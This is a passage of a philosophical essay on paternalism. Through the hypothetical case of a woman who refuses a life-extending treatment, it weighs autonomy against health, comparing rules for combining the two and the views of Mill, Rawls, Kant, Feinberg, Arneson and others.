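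How well patients are protected depends heavily on who judges the size of an intrusion. Pope discusses a patient in a fragile state, with inoperable cancer, who is about to take a long-planned trip to Australia. She asks her doctor whether she has cancer, and he tells her that she is as well as she was ten years ago. Pope classes this lie as a small intrusion because it is temporary. But if she has six months to live and the trip lasts three weeks, the lie covers more than a tenth of her remaining life, and she might have spent those weeks differently. A test that lets a doctor call this a small intrusion protects patients less than its seven conditions suggest.

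The test is still demanding. Pope thinks it would let the state ban smoking but not silicone breast implants, because the evidence that implants cause significant harm is too weak and people who want them have a strong interest in having them. The test would probably also rule out the woman's treatment, even though the treatment leaves her five healthy years better off under the sum rule with w = 100.

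### Inferring a weight from examples

Pope and Arneson both look for cases in which interfering reduces autonomy only slightly and prevents a great deal of harm. Such cases can show that autonomy can be outweighed, but they are poor evidence that its weight is small. Suppose a smoking ban would give someone six more healthy years and lower her autonomy by only 0.01. The ban would benefit her at any w below 600. At w = 500, it would leave her one healthy year better off, while the treatment would give the woman ten years but lower her autonomy by 0.05, a loss worth 25 years. A person could therefore support the ban and still think the treatment terrible for the woman.

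*Can identity-relative paternalism shift the focus from the principle of autonomy?* (2023) observes that defenders of paternalism in bioethics often question whether autonomy should always outweigh other principles. They need only one convincing exception to show that it shouldn't, but to show that autonomy has a modest weight, they would have to say how large a loss of autonomy is worth accepting for how large a gain in health or longevity.

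Judgements about particular cases can at least narrow the range. An interference makes someone better off only if w is less than the healthy years she gains divided by the autonomy she loses, and worse off only if w is greater. Suppose a seat-belt law adds a tenth of a year to the average person's healthy life and lowers autonomy by 0.0001. Anyone who thinks the law benefits people must accept a w below 1,000. Suppose a ban on mountaineering would add one healthy year to a climber's life and lower her autonomy by 0.02. Anyone who thinks this would be bad for her must accept a w above 50. The treatment would benefit the woman only if w is below 200, so these two judgements don't settle whether it would.

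The method works only if the judgements are about well-being. Somebody may oppose the mountaineering ban because it violates the climber's rights, while accepting that she would be better off without her hobby. That objection puts no lower limit on w.

Lowering the upper limit would require different examples, in which someone loses much of her control over her life for a small gain in health and is clearly better off. At w = 20, for instance, a person would be better off giving up half of her autonomy for eleven more healthy years. Conly's bans and Pope's seat belts don't support that conclusion, and Arneson might well reject it, given what he says about a life spent following other people's orders.

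## Judging the case that autonomy comes first

The examples that favour a modest weight are also compatible with a very large one. But under the sum rule, enough healthy years will make up for any loss of autonomy, however large the weight on autonomy. Someone who thinks that no number of years could make up for some losses needs a priority rule. Under lexical priority, lives are compared on autonomy first, and health only breaks ties. Discontinuity allows people to trade small amounts of autonomy for health, but not large ones. Support for a priority rule might come from Mill, from comparisons of whole lives, from John Rawls's theory of justice or from Kant.

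### Mill on value and on knowledge

Mill's case against paternalism combines a claim about value with a claim about knowledge. He makes the claim about value in the third chapter of *On Liberty*, where he calls the free development of individuality "one of the leading essentials of well-being". He accepts that a man who let others plan his life might follow a good path and stay out of harm's way, but asks what such a man would be worth as a human being. He also thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange people for machines in human form, even if the machines could build houses, grow corn and fight battles.

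These passages support putting self-direction on the list of goods, but not putting it first, because well-being can have several leading essentials. Mill also says that people exercise their judgement and self-control in proportion to how much of their conduct they decide for themselves, so someone who loses one decision among thousands should lose little of the benefit. The woman may not have lost even that, because Mill compares mental powers to muscles, which improve only with use, and she used hers when she thought about the treatment and refused it. Doctors who overrode her once would not undo that exercise, although if they overrode her every month, she might stop bothering to think.

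Mill's remark that a man's way of laying out his existence is best "because it is his own mode" sounds more like a claim of priority. But he goes on to say that a man can't get a coat or boots to fit him unless they are made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and that fitting him with a life is harder still. This argument is about what suits the man, so it weakens as other people learn more about him. A tailor who had his measurements could make him a good coat without consulting him. If Mill meant instead that a life is better when the person living it has shaped it, other people's knowledge of him doesn't weaken the argument. The text supports both readings, but neither implies that shaping one's own life outranks everything else.

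Mill makes the claim about knowledge, that people understand their own circumstances best, in the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*. He adds that society has to rely on general presumptions, which may be false and which officials may misapply even when true. He says the strongest argument against public interference in purely personal conduct is that when the public does interfere, it probably does so wrongly and in the wrong place.

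That can justify a strict policy without any ranking of goods. Suppose officials may impose a treatment on 100 people who have refused it, and that each person's autonomy falls by 0.05. In the good cases the treatment adds ten healthy years. In the bad cases its side effects take away five. Under the sum rule with w = 100, each good case leaves someone five healthy years better off and each bad case leaves someone ten years worse off. If the officials can't tell the cases apart and 60 of the 100 are good, they do a total of 300 years of good and 400 of harm. They should therefore never impose the treatment, although most of the people concerned would have gained from it. (The figures are hypothetical.)

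The officials in this example give autonomy only an ordinary weight. If they chose their patients well enough that 90 cases in 100 were good, they would do 450 years of good and 100 of harm, and the ban would no longer make sense. Under lexical priority, their success rate would not matter. Arneson's encyclopedia entry describes the same kind of practical argument, that strictly refusing to allow paternalism does more good in the long run than permitting it.

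Dworkin notes that Mill, in *Principles of Political Economy*, thought people's judgement deserved less deference when they were deciding irrevocably what would be best for them at some distant time. Mill's reason was that they had no experience of the life they were deciding about. If the treatment works only when given at 40, the woman's refusal is a decision of this kind, since she has never been 85. But her doctors may never have been 85 either, and their decision would also be irrevocable. Dworkin also quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who complained that Mill gave the average person "too much of the psychology of a middle-aged man" with settled desires.

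In an early paper, *Mill versus Paternalism*, Arneson (1980) defended a much stricter reading of Mill. He argued that Mill's absolute ban on paternalism, on its best interpretation, could survive recent criticism and was more appealing than the alternatives. Hannikainen (2009), in *Autonomía, libertad y bienestar*, explains that on Arneson's reading, violating a person's autonomy is always unacceptable, however good the consequences. One alternative Arneson opposed was Dworkin's view that the state may restrict people's liberty in order to improve their ability to lead rationally ordered lives. Arneson worried that this view failed to protect people whose plans were less than fully rational. He thought its logic would also let a state ban tobacco and fried food, because they shorten life and so leave people less time to be free.

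That is a good objection to measuring autonomy by the number of choices a person will have. By that measure, almost anything that prolonged the woman's life would make her more autonomous, including a treatment she had refused. But Arneson's reading doesn't support lexical priority among the goods in her life. A defender of the ban can accept the sum rule as an account of her well-being and deny that her well-being determines what her doctors may do.

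This position is also hard to attribute to Mill, who said in *On Liberty* that he gave up any advantage from the idea of abstract right and took utility as the ultimate appeal on all ethical questions. Tarrant (2004), in *Did John Stuart Mill Reconcile Commitment to Liberty*, quotes this alongside Mill's statement that a person's independence is "of right, absolute". The strict policy reconciles the two remarks fairly well, as long as outsiders do make too many mistakes. Arneson later changed his mind about paternalism, and says in his essay on Feinberg that in 1980 he had defended something close to an absolute ban, "not very consistently or successfully".

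### Comparing whole lives

A more direct argument for priority compares whole lives. In one, a woman directs her own affairs for 80 healthy years. In the other, somebody else makes every decision for her, but she is healthy and content for much longer. Many people would say that the managed life is worse however long it lasts. An objective list theorist can explain why. As *The Elements of Well-Being* points out, a life full of pleasure could still be of low quality on that theory because it lacked autonomy, friendship and the other goods on the list.

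Griffin doubted that enough small amounts of well-being must always add up to more than any larger amount. If he is right, adding years to a managed life might not make it better than the self-directed one, and someone who prefers the self-directed life to a managed life of ten thousand years hasn't necessarily miscalculated.

Even so, the judgement about the managed life is compatible with very different rules for combining autonomy and health. The table applies the five rules to that life and to the woman's treatment, using the same hypothetical constants as before.

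| Rule | Could a fully managed life match 80 self-directed years? | Does the treatment leave the woman better off? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Yes, at 180 years | Yes |
| Product | No | Yes |
| Floor | No length makes it acceptable | Yes |
| Discontinuity | No | No, but a healthy life of more than about 133 years would |
| Lexical priority | No | No, and no length of life would |

Only the sum rule conflicts with the judgement that no lifespan would make up for having someone else run one's entire life. The product rule is consistent with it, because any number of years multiplied by zero autonomy is zero, yet under that rule the treatment is still good for the woman. So a person can be certain of the judgement and still think that ten years would more than make up for a fall in autonomy from 1.00 to 0.95.

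The comparison could support lexical priority only if it involved a slight loss of autonomy. Suppose a laboratory runs an extra test on a man's blood without asking him, and his doctor learns from it that he has a cancer he would otherwise have discovered too late. He lives for another thirty years. Suppose also that the test lowered his autonomy by 0.001. Lexical priority implies that his life went worse than if he had died of the cancer. Someone might think the laboratory wronged him, but hardly anyone would say that it made his life go worse. Discontinuity avoids this implication because it allows a large enough gain in health to make up for a small loss of autonomy.

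A defender of lexical priority could deny that the test reduced the man's autonomy at all, since he would have agreed to it and has lost no option he wanted. That is a reasonable reply in his case, but it doesn't cover everyone who gains from a small interference, because some of them would have refused. Arneson contrasts a seat-belt law with a theocracy that dictates how to respond to virtually every important choice in life. Some drivers do object to wearing seat belts, but they lose far less autonomy than people living under the theocracy, and only the theocracy resembles the fully managed life.

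Another problem with the comparison is that similar ones would put other goods first too. Someone could make all her own decisions for ten thousand years but be in severe pain, with no friends and no pleasure of any kind. Her life would seem worse than an ordinary one of 80 years. By the same reasoning, freedom from pain should come first, and perhaps friendship should too. But these goods can't all come first, because no two goods can each have lexical priority over the other.

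However, several goods can each have a floor, as Carlson's objective list theory suggests. On that theory, as Knutsson reports it, an impoverished life can become a very good one only by gaining a new kind of good, and that improvement can't be arbitrarily slight. Giving some control to a person who has never had any would be such an improvement, but raising someone's autonomy from 0.95 to 1.00 would not, because she already has plenty.

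So comparing whole lives gives good reason to believe that health can't make up for losing all or nearly all of one's autonomy, but it is much weaker evidence about where the floor lies. Someone could agree with everything so far and put the floor at 0.80, at 0.30 or at no definite point. In all of these cases, the woman's fall to 0.95 would leave her well above it.

### Rawls's priority of liberty

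In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls defends the best-known priority rule in modern political philosophy, which gives certain basic liberties lexical priority over economic and social advantages. These liberties include the right to vote and freedom of speech, conscience and the person. A government may restrict a basic liberty only for the sake of liberty itself. It may not abolish elections in return for faster economic growth, even if everyone would become richer.

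Rawls's rule applies only once a society has developed far enough materially for its citizens to exercise these liberties effectively. Until then, the society may limit some liberties if this is necessary to reach a stage at which everyone can enjoy them. His rule is therefore closer to Griffin's discontinuity than to the claim that the smallest amount of liberty always outranks any amount of wealth.

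Rawls argues for the priority of liberty by imagining people who choose principles for their society without knowing their own wealth, talents, religion or plans. Someone who might turn out to be a devout member of a minority faith would be foolish to accept a society that could suppress her religion to raise average incomes.

Hart criticised this argument in *Rawls on Liberty and Its Priority* (1973). The example of freedom of conscience supports the argument, because many people would sooner be poor than give up their religion. But some people care very little about politics and might gladly give up certain political liberties for a much higher standard of living. Someone who doesn't know her own temperament can't rule out being one of them, so it isn't clear why she should forbid the exchange in advance. Hart suspected that Rawls was relying on an undefended ideal of a public-spirited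 citizen who regards political activity as one of the chief goods in life.

Rawls later accepted that his argument had a gap and offered a different one, which emphasised that basic liberties protect people's capacity to form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. This brings his view closer to the concern for autonomy, but Hart's worry still applies to anyone who wants autonomy to come first in every person's well-being. Some people would rather run their own lives for 80 years than have slightly less control for 90. Others would readily take the extra decade. An objective list theorist may say that the second group is wrong, but she can't take her argument from Rawls's theory, because he sought principles that people could accept while disagreeing about what makes a life good.

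Even if Rawls's ranking is correct for a society's institutions, it doesn't directly apply to the goods in one person's life. Part of its purpose is to protect some citizens from others. Without it, a majority could make itself richer by taking away a minority's right to worship. In the woman's case, the same person gains the years and loses the control. That reason for the ranking therefore doesn't apply to her, though there may still be other good reasons not to override her.

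Rawls noticed that lexical priority is workable only if people can fully satisfy the first requirement, since otherwise they never reach the second. A government can secure the right to vote for all adults and then turn to the economy, but autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1 has no comparable stopping point below 1.00. Almost everyone could be slightly more self-directed, for example by reading one more contract before signing it or depending a little less on relatives for advice. If every such improvement had to come before any gain in health, health would matter only in choosing between options that were equal in autonomy.

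A floor would avoid this problem, because a person can reach it. Someone impressed by Rawls could give priority only to a short list of basic decisions, which might well include decisions about one's own body. That would protect the woman's refusal because of the kind of decision it is, even if overriding it would lower her autonomy only slightly on the scale. But this would be a claim about which powers to guarantee her, and it wouldn't show that a life with an autonomy of 1.00 and 80 healthy years is better than one with 0.95 and 90.

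### The Kantian ban on exchange

Kantians have a different reason for refusing to trade autonomy for other goods. Kant held that we must treat humanity, in ourselves as well as in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. "Humanity" here means rational agency, the capacity to set ends, plan how to achieve them and act for reasons. On this view, nothing is more valuable than that capacity, so no finite benefit could justify giving any of it up.

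Arneson examines this argument as Kant applied it to suicide. On this view, it is always wrong to exchange rational agency for mere benefits. A person who kills herself to escape pain exchanges her remaining time as a rational agent for relief, so doing this is always wrong.

Arneson argues against the ban on exchange by imagining that he is dying slowly of a disease that has left him incapacitated. He can do nothing significant for himself or anyone else. Painkillers barely help, and he faces many months of severe pain. He still has some rational agency, because he can work at some crossword puzzles each day. Under the ban, he must not end his life, since doing so would trade away the agency he exercises on the crosswords. Arneson finds this conclusion impossible to believe.

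Arneson thinks the case for putting autonomy first goes wrong by treating rational agency as a single thing of unlimited worth, when it is a bundle of abilities that each come in degrees. Much of our reverence for it comes from what it usually lets people do, such as develop their talents or make something worthwhile of their lives. When illness destroys nearly all these possibilities, the agency that remains may have very modest value, and it can be reasonable to give it up to escape terrible pain. Arneson adds that even the agency of a capable person in good circumstances has "some large but finite value".

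The crossword case is a strong objection to lexical priority, under which even a small amount of agency outranks any amount of relief. It doesn't refute discontinuity, because someone could hold that a great deal of agency outranks any amount of comfort or pleasure while a small amount doesn't, and Arneson's patient has only a small amount left. Arneson's further claim that even full agency has finite value needs other support. Discontinuity could also hold even if that claim is true. In the hypothetical formula used earlier, full autonomy contributes 100 units to a life, and health contributes fewer than 40 however much of it there is.

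A Kantian could also say that the pain matters because it interferes with the patient's thinking, so ending it does not trade agency for mere comfort. But ending his life ends his agency completely. If only agency counted, he should endure the pain for as long as he could still think well enough to answer a crossword clue.

Even if the ban on exchange were sound, it would be an awkward basis for protecting the woman's refusal, because it concerns her capacity to choose, not whether she gets what she chooses. The treatment leaves that capacity intact, and if she would otherwise be too ill to think clearly after 80, it gives her ten more years to use it. A rule that put preserving rational agency first would then favour treating her. The rule would also count against a patient who had thought carefully and decided to die, since the argument condemns her suicide however autonomously she chose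 it.

A Kantian can reply that a duty not to throw away one's own agency doesn't give other people permission to enforce it, and that doctors who overrode the woman would still be treating her as a mere means to her own good. That may be right, but this objection concerns how they treat her, and it would apply even if autonomy were a fairly minor part of her well-being.

The philosopher J. David Velleman makes this separation explicit in a defence of the Kantian view that Arneson discusses. Velleman holds that a person's dignity is a value in her, not a value for her, and that it is the reason her well-being matters. If he is right, weighing her dignity against a gain in well-being, such as ten healthy years, would be a kind of category mistake.

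## Judging whether autonomy should be weighed at all

Velleman's claim about dignity raises a doubt about every rule considered so far. Even lexical priority compares a person's autonomy with other things that are good for her. Some philosophers think a competent person's decision about her own life shouldn't be compared with these things at all, because it determines what other people may do. On their view, the treatment could be very good for the woman and still be wrong to impose.

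### Feinberg's personal sovereignty

Joel Feinberg defended an uncompromising version of this view in *Harm to Self* (1986). He held that every competent adult has a right of personal sovereignty, which gives her alone authority over the part of her life that doesn't directly involve other people's interests. As Malm explains in *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005), it makes no difference how large the harm the state wants to prevent is or how little coercion it would use. Feinberg called sovereignty "an all or nothing concept" that covers even trivial matters.

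He compared autonomy to a country's sovereignty. If a foreign government sent soldiers ten metres across the border to drain a malarial swamp, it would violate the country's sovereignty however many lives it saved. Likewise, the woman's doctors may not override her, whether doing so would give her ten healthy years or fifty, and whether it would reduce her autonomy by 0.05 or by 0.0001.

The right belongs to the person as she is now. Arneson explains that she may waive it, commit herself in advance, or make choices her older self will regret. The woman's doctors therefore cannot override the right by predicting that she will be glad of the treatment at 85. Unlike the Kantian ban on exchanging rational agency for benefits, Feinberg's right lets a person give up as much of her own future as she likes.

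Feinberg was writing about criminal law, and he accepted that a government might tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking. Arneson isn't sure how far beyond criminal law Feinberg meant the right to extend, but thinks Feinberg's arguments also rule out private individuals using force on someone for her own good, which would cover the woman's treatment.

Feinberg's theory of well-being makes his position easier to accept. He thought a person's good ultimately depends on what she wants for its own sake. Arneson suggests that if someone's good is only the satisfaction of her desires, letting her rights override it may not be so serious. On an objective list theory, ten more healthy years are valuable to the woman whether or not she wants them, so a right that makes them irrelevant needs a stronger defence.

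### How a benefit can stop counting

Feinberg wrote that paternalistic reasons are invalid, and Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, works out what this could mean. Normally, the fact that an action would do someone good is a reason to do it. On Grill's reading of Feinberg, a sufficiently voluntary choice invalidates that reason for anyone who would have to interfere with the choice. The ten years would still be good for the woman, but they would give her doctors no reason to treat her against her will.

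This differs from a side constraint, which forbids an action whatever the reasons for it, and from giving liberty lexical priority over other reasons. The table applies each rule to the woman's refusal.

| Rule | Can her ten healthy years justify treating her? | Can they break a tie between other reasons? | Can danger to other people justify treating her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weighing | Yes, if they outweigh her liberty | Yes | Yes |
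| Side constraint | No | No tie can arise | No |
| Lexical priority of her liberty | No | Yes | Only if their safety ranks at least as high as her liberty |
| Invalidation | No | No | Yes |

Suppose the treatment would also stop her spreading a dangerous infection. Under invalidation, the danger to other people could outweigh her liberty and justify treating her. If the two balanced exactly, the benefit to her could justify treatment under lexical priority but not under invalidation.

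Invalidation also allows a pattern that no lexical ranking can reproduce. Other people's safety can outweigh the woman's liberty. Her own good can outweigh other people's safety when nobody's liberty is at stake, as when a doctor with time for only one patient saves her from a serious illness rather than someone else from a mild one. Yet her own good can never outweigh her liberty. A lexical ranking would have to place other people's safety at least as high as her liberty, and her liberty above her own good, so her good could never outweigh their safety.

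### Authority and standing

Grill describes how a person's good could stop counting, but a defender of sovereignty also has to explain why it should. Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, distinguishes autonomy as a benefit from autonomy as something a person can demand. In his example, parents at a family dinner may insist that a small child eat her vegetables and give her protests little or no weight of their own, but they shouldn't pester her to eat her broccoli when she comes home in middle age.

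One explanation is that running her own life now matters more to her well-being. Darwall agrees, but asks us to suppose that her parents have taken this into account and concluded, even correctly, that she would still be better off eating the broccoli. He thinks they are wrong to let her welfare settle the matter, because doing so fails to respect her authority to demand that they let her choose.

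If Darwall is right, the fall from 1.00 to 0.95 measures at most what the woman loses. It doesn't measure her authority to refuse, which she would have even if the loss were zero.

Darwall's view also differs from the view that autonomy is only a good to promote in cases where one interference would prevent another. Suppose that seeing you override Anna's decision would shock Ben into not overriding Carla's. If autonomy were only a good to promote, it would make no difference whether you overrode Anna, because one person would lose her say either way. Darwall thinks Anna's demand gives you a reason not to override her yourself, even if Ben then overrides Carla.

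Groll, in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, argues that people can fail to respect someone's will even when they do what he wants because he wants it. Van Oosterum (2024), in *Paternalism and Exclusion*, illustrates the problem with a doctor who treats a patient's refusal as one factor in working out what would be good for him. The patient might be annoyed even if the doctor decided in his favor, because his refusal should have made that calculation irrelevant. Groll calls such a will "structurally decisive", meaning that it settles the question because of whose will it is, not because it outweighs everything else.

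The woman's doctors could make this mistake even if they leave her alone. Suppose they adopt her own weight of 300, calculate that treatment would take away autonomy worth fifteen years and add only ten, and so don't treat her, as she asked. They would still have treated her if the drug had added twenty years, so her refusal prevailed only because the benefit was small enough. The sum rule can't account for this complaint, because her life goes exactly as it would have if they had deferred to her from the start.

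### Deciding where one's own weight goes

Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, gives people's decisions a special role while still judging actions by what they promote. Consequentialists usually take a person into account by promoting her well-being, but Sobel objects that people also care about other things. Someone might prefer saving 10,000 acres of rain forest to a big boost to her career, even though the boost would be better for her. A moral theory that counted only her well-being would give weight to the career boost but not to her concern for the forest.

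He compares this to a waiter whose customer orders a salad. The waiter asks what she would want if health didn't matter, she says ice cream, and he brings her ice cream. The waiter has given her something she wants in one sense, but he chose which of her wants to act on.

Sobel proposes an "autonomy principle" under which each person, once adequately informed, decides which of her concerns receive her share of moral weight. She can't decide how large her share is, because then anyone could outvote everyone else. The woman could put her whole share behind having her refusal respected rather than behind her extra healthy years. Because the treatment affects nobody else, no other person's share would count against hers, and the doctors should leave her alone.

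In her case, Sobel reaches Feinberg's conclusion without a right that blocks reasons. The two views can differ in other cases. Sobel's principle follows what a person would want if she were fully informed, so it might not protect a refusal that she would withdraw on learning more, even if Feinberg would count it as voluntary enough. It also has no special restriction on interfering with people oneself. Suppose that overriding Anna would stop Ben from overriding two other people, and that all three put their weight behind not being overridden. Other things being equal, Sobel's principle would favour overriding Anna.

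Sobel notes that if morality required everyone to promote well-being, a person alone on a desert island would have a duty to do what was best for her, even if she cared more about something else. He counts this against the requirement. Arneson uses the example of Robinson Crusoe, and thinks he does have a duty not to throw his life away for frivolous reasons.

### Slight interferences and enormous benefits

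Arneson thinks no moral right is absolute, because every right protects an interest, and a breach can damage that interest a great deal or hardly at all. Taking someone's spare shirt button breaches the same property right as emptying her house. In Arneson's examples, a seat-belt law and a theocracy both breach the right against paternalism, but to very different degrees. The only thing to weigh against this right is the good of the person it protects, since interfering for anyone else's sake wouldn't be paternalistic. A slight interference can do that person enormous good, and Arneson calls it fanaticism to insist on the right in such cases.

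Darwall could reply that the right against paternalism rests on a person's authority, so it doesn't weaken when paternalism damages her interests less. This position is consistent but hard to hold in extreme cases. Suppose the man whose extra blood test revealed a cancer had told the laboratory not to run the test, because he dislikes fuss. If his instruction was voluntary enough, Feinberg's view implies that the thirty years he stood to gain gave the laboratory no reason to run it.

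Arneson's best-known counterexample is the Pouting Young Adult. Tom has suffered a disappointment, perhaps losing a job he wanted or a shelter rabbit that somebody else adopted first. He is competent and not mentally ill, and he knows that he would get over it. But he has no interest in getting over it, and wants to kill himself to express his disappointment. On Feinberg's view, Tom's choice gives him a right to do so. Arneson thinks a theory that implies this has gone radically wrong.

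Arneson stipulates that Tom's choice meets the standard for voluntariness. In practice, probably nobody in Tom's state of mind would be choosing voluntarily, which gives other people good reason to stop him. But Feinberg didn't dismiss such cases by denying that anyone could meet the standard. He discussed a similar one and called it the "litmus test" for telling a paternalist from a liberal.

Tom's case shows that a right against paternalism can have exceptions, but Arneson's own explanation of it does little to support treating the woman. He believes everyone has a duty to make something worthwhile of their life, for themselves or for others, and that coercion might be justified when someone fails badly enough. Tom would fail in this duty, but a woman who lives well for eighty healthy years and declines another ten hasn't wasted her life, so the duty gives her doctors no ground for overriding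 her.

### Grill's objections and the reply from voluntariness

Grill attacks invalidation on four grounds, none of which assumes that people are mistaken about their own good. He first changes Mill's bridge example. The person about to cross is now calm, intelligent and well informed about the bridge's general condition, but she has miscalculated and it won't hold her. Bystanders have checked more carefully. Her choice is about as voluntary as ordinary choices are, so under invalidation her good would be an invalid reason for stopping her, and she would fall to her death.

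Feinberg requires only that a choice be "voluntary enough", and he demands more voluntariness when the risk is grave or irreversible. He could therefore answer that a choice resting on a miscalculation isn't voluntary enough when death is the likely result. Grill replies that however high the threshold, someone could narrowly pass it and still make a small mistake with terrible consequences.

Grill also objects to making the required degree of voluntariness depend on risk. A well-planned philosophical suicide is five times as risky as a five-player game of Russian roulette, so Feinberg's test demands less voluntariness from the roulette players. Grill finds this absurd, since he thinks a choice's protection should depend on the kind of liberty at stake and how much it is worth. Pope's distinction between mountaineering and seat belts is closer to this view than a test of voluntariness is.

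Arneson adds that requiring choices to be voluntary fits poorly with comparing a person to a sovereign country. Other countries have no right to invade to correct economic policies based on delusions. If personal sovereignty were similar, it would protect confused choices as well as clear-headed ones, which hardly anyone accepts. Feinberg therefore has to explain why a choice that is just voluntary enough should get much more protection than one that falls just short.

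Grill's second example is a stunt that endangers both the performer and a passer-by. To use invented numbers, suppose her liberty is a reason of strength 10 against stopping her, while the passer-by's safety is a reason of strength 8 for stopping her and her own health is a reason of strength 3. Together, the two reasons for stopping her outweigh her liberty, 11 to 10. Invalidation removes her health from the comparison, leaving 8 against 10, so the stunt goes ahead. Grill finds this peculiar because the performer herself might agree that her health is a valid reason of that strength, and object only that people exaggerate the danger to the passer-by.

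This is the easiest of the four for Feinberg to resist. He can say that the risk to her health is hers to take, and that if the danger to the passer-by isn't enough to justify stopping the stunt, nobody should stop it. She may agree that her health matters without agreeing that it gives others a reason to use force.

His third objection concerns young teenagers. They have some ability to direct their own lives, and their liberty matters, yet almost everyone thinks adults may sometimes restrict it for their good. Grill asks why, if ordinary weighing can do justice to a thirteen-year-old's liberty, it can't do justice to an adult's. Darwall would answer that the adult has an authority the child is still growing into. That explains why the two cases might differ in kind, but the authority rests on abilities that develop gradually, so it's unclear why it would invalidate a reason all at once.

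Grill's fourth objection is about this sudden change. Suppose we could score voluntariness from 0 to 1, with 0.50 as the threshold, and the woman's liberty counted as much against treatment as five healthy years would count for it. If her refusal scored 0.49, her ten extra years would count in full, and the balance would favour treatment by five years. At 0.51, those ten years would not count at all, and the balance would be five years against treatment. If she had slightly more information, a clearly justified treatment could become clearly unjustified.

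Grill recommends that anti-paternalists let a person's good count for less as her choice becomes more voluntary. A simple way to do this is to multiply the ten years by 1 minus the voluntariness score. They would then count as 5.1 years at 0.49 and 4.9 at 0.51, which removes the jump, because the balance would move only from 0.1 in favour of treatment to 0.1 against. The woman's refusal is close to fully voluntary, so her extra years would still count for almost nothing. But this discount doesn't help with the bridge, because the person crossing it also scores close to 1.

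### Rights that can be overridden

Someone persuaded by Tom's case could still accept a right against paternalism but deny that it is absolute. Arneson allows for a weak right of autonomy, which other reasons can outweigh. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who says that a person infringes a right whenever she does what it forbids, but violates it only if she also acts wrongly. On this view, holding Tom back would infringe his right without violating it.

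Van Oosterum doubts that Groll can take this way out. Neither Groll nor David Enoch, who holds a similar view, thinks paternalism is always wrong. Both rely on something like Joseph Raz's idea of an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Raz's example is Ann, a banker so tired after a long day that she has a reason not to act on her own assessment of an investment. Enoch's example is a friend who asks for a loan that he will spend on something bad for himself. Enoch thinks it is fine to believe this about the friend but wrong to refuse the loan because of it.

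Van Oosterum presents a dilemma. If Tom's will excludes his good as a reason for acting, no amount of good can justify stopping him. If enough good can justify stopping him, his will was only a strong reason to be weighed against others. Exempting certain decisions, such as suicide, from the exclusion looks arbitrary. Van Oosterum suspects that people want the exemption because so much of Tom's well-being is at stake, but his well-being is what his will was supposed to exclude.

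He prefers to weigh a person's good against her autonomy openly and to ask what makes each reason stronger or weaker. Tom has a whole life to lose, and the choice doesn't mean much to him. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood is making a choice that matters far more to her autonomy, so a transfusion may not be justified even if it would save her life. On this approach, as on Pope's test, the strength of the woman's claim depends on how much her refusal means to her.

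Enoch objects that working out which reason is stronger already intrudes on something that isn't the doctors' business. Van Oosterum borrows Malm's distinction between recognising a conflict between two reasons and imposing a view about how to settle it. He accepts that his approach imposes a view, but says anti-paternalists do too, since they think the reasons against interfering should generally win.

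That reply overstates how alike the two sides are. The woman's life follows her own way of settling the conflict if the doctors leave her alone, and theirs if they treat her. An anti-paternalist imposes a rule on the doctors but not a view about health on the patient.

### Whether an overridable right has a price

If a large enough benefit can override a right, the right may seem to have a price after all. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, describes how the benefit needed could vary. He thinks paternalism is wrong because one person substitutes her judgement for another's, but that this wrong comes in degrees. It depends on which of three abilities the paternalist interferes with:

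- recognition, or seeing that an option is worth considering at all
- discrimination, or weighing options and choosing among them
- satisfaction, or carrying out what one has chosen

Cholbi's example is a recovered alcoholic who wants her adult son not to drink. She could try to keep him from ever finding out that alcohol has any appeal, by choosing restaurants that don't serve it and driving away friends who drink, which interferes with recognition. She could exaggerate the dangers, which interferes with discrimination. Or, if he has already decided not to drink, she could hide an invitation to a bar, which interferes only with satisfaction. Cholbi thinks the first is the most objectionable and the last the least, because the earlier abilities determine what the later ones can act on, and because interfering with them shows deeper mistrust. A benefit large enough to justify the first would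 therefore justify the others, but not the other way round.

Surprisingly, this ranking implies that hiding from the woman the fact that anyone could refuse the treatment would be the worst paternalistic wrong. Using false stories about old age to frighten her into accepting it would come next. Drugging her tea after she had refused seems the mildest, since it leaves her thinking untouched and only stops her from carrying out her decision. Cholbi's own example of interfering with satisfaction is tying someone to a chair to keep her from a dessert.

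He would add that drugging her is also wrong in other ways. Paternalistic acts are often also acts of violence, theft or deception, and these further wrongs can make the mildest form of paternalism the worst option overall. In *Paternalism and Rights*, Groll (2018) describes Fatima, who loves loud concerts and ignores her doctors' warning that she could lose her hearing within a year unless she wears earplugs. Suppose a friend takes her car keys to keep her at home. The friend has interfered with her evening for her own good, but he has also taken her property, which would need justifying even if he only wanted to borrow the car.

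Cholbi gives no figures, so suppose that drugging the woman's tea would be permissible only if it gave her at least eight more healthy years. At w = 100, five years would make up for her lost autonomy. If the drug added six, she would be better off, but her doctors would still be wrong to drug her. So far, "price" has meant the number of years that would compensate her, here five, rather than the number that would justify drugging her.

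The two figures also depend on different things. If a virus had the same effect on her as the drug, she would lose about as much autonomy on Wall's account of options, but nobody would need a justification. If she agreed to the treatment, her doctors would no longer need to show that it added eight years. And if they treated her against her will to add ten years, they might still owe her an apology. Van Oosterum reports a comparison by the philosopher David Owens, in which someone breaks a promise to meet a friend in order to help a road accident victim. Owens says she has wronged the friend, although she did the right thing.

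So an overridable right isn't simply a large weight on autonomy within a person's well-being. But anyone who accepts such a right still has to say how large a benefit would override it, and Cholbi's ranking doesn't settle this because it only puts the wrongs in order. The woman's doctors may treat her if the minimum benefit is eight years, but not if it is twelve. If a treatment offered her a thousand healthy years, they could go ahead under either minimum, but Feinberg's right would still forbid it.

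## Testing a priority rule against risk and against its own aim

So far, everyone deciding about the woman has known exactly what the treatment would do. Doctors seldom know that much, so a rule that puts autonomy first must also cover acts that might reduce someone's autonomy but probably won't. It must also handle losses that vary by small degrees, and it should not end up recommending the interference its supporters wanted to rule out.

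### When health would never count

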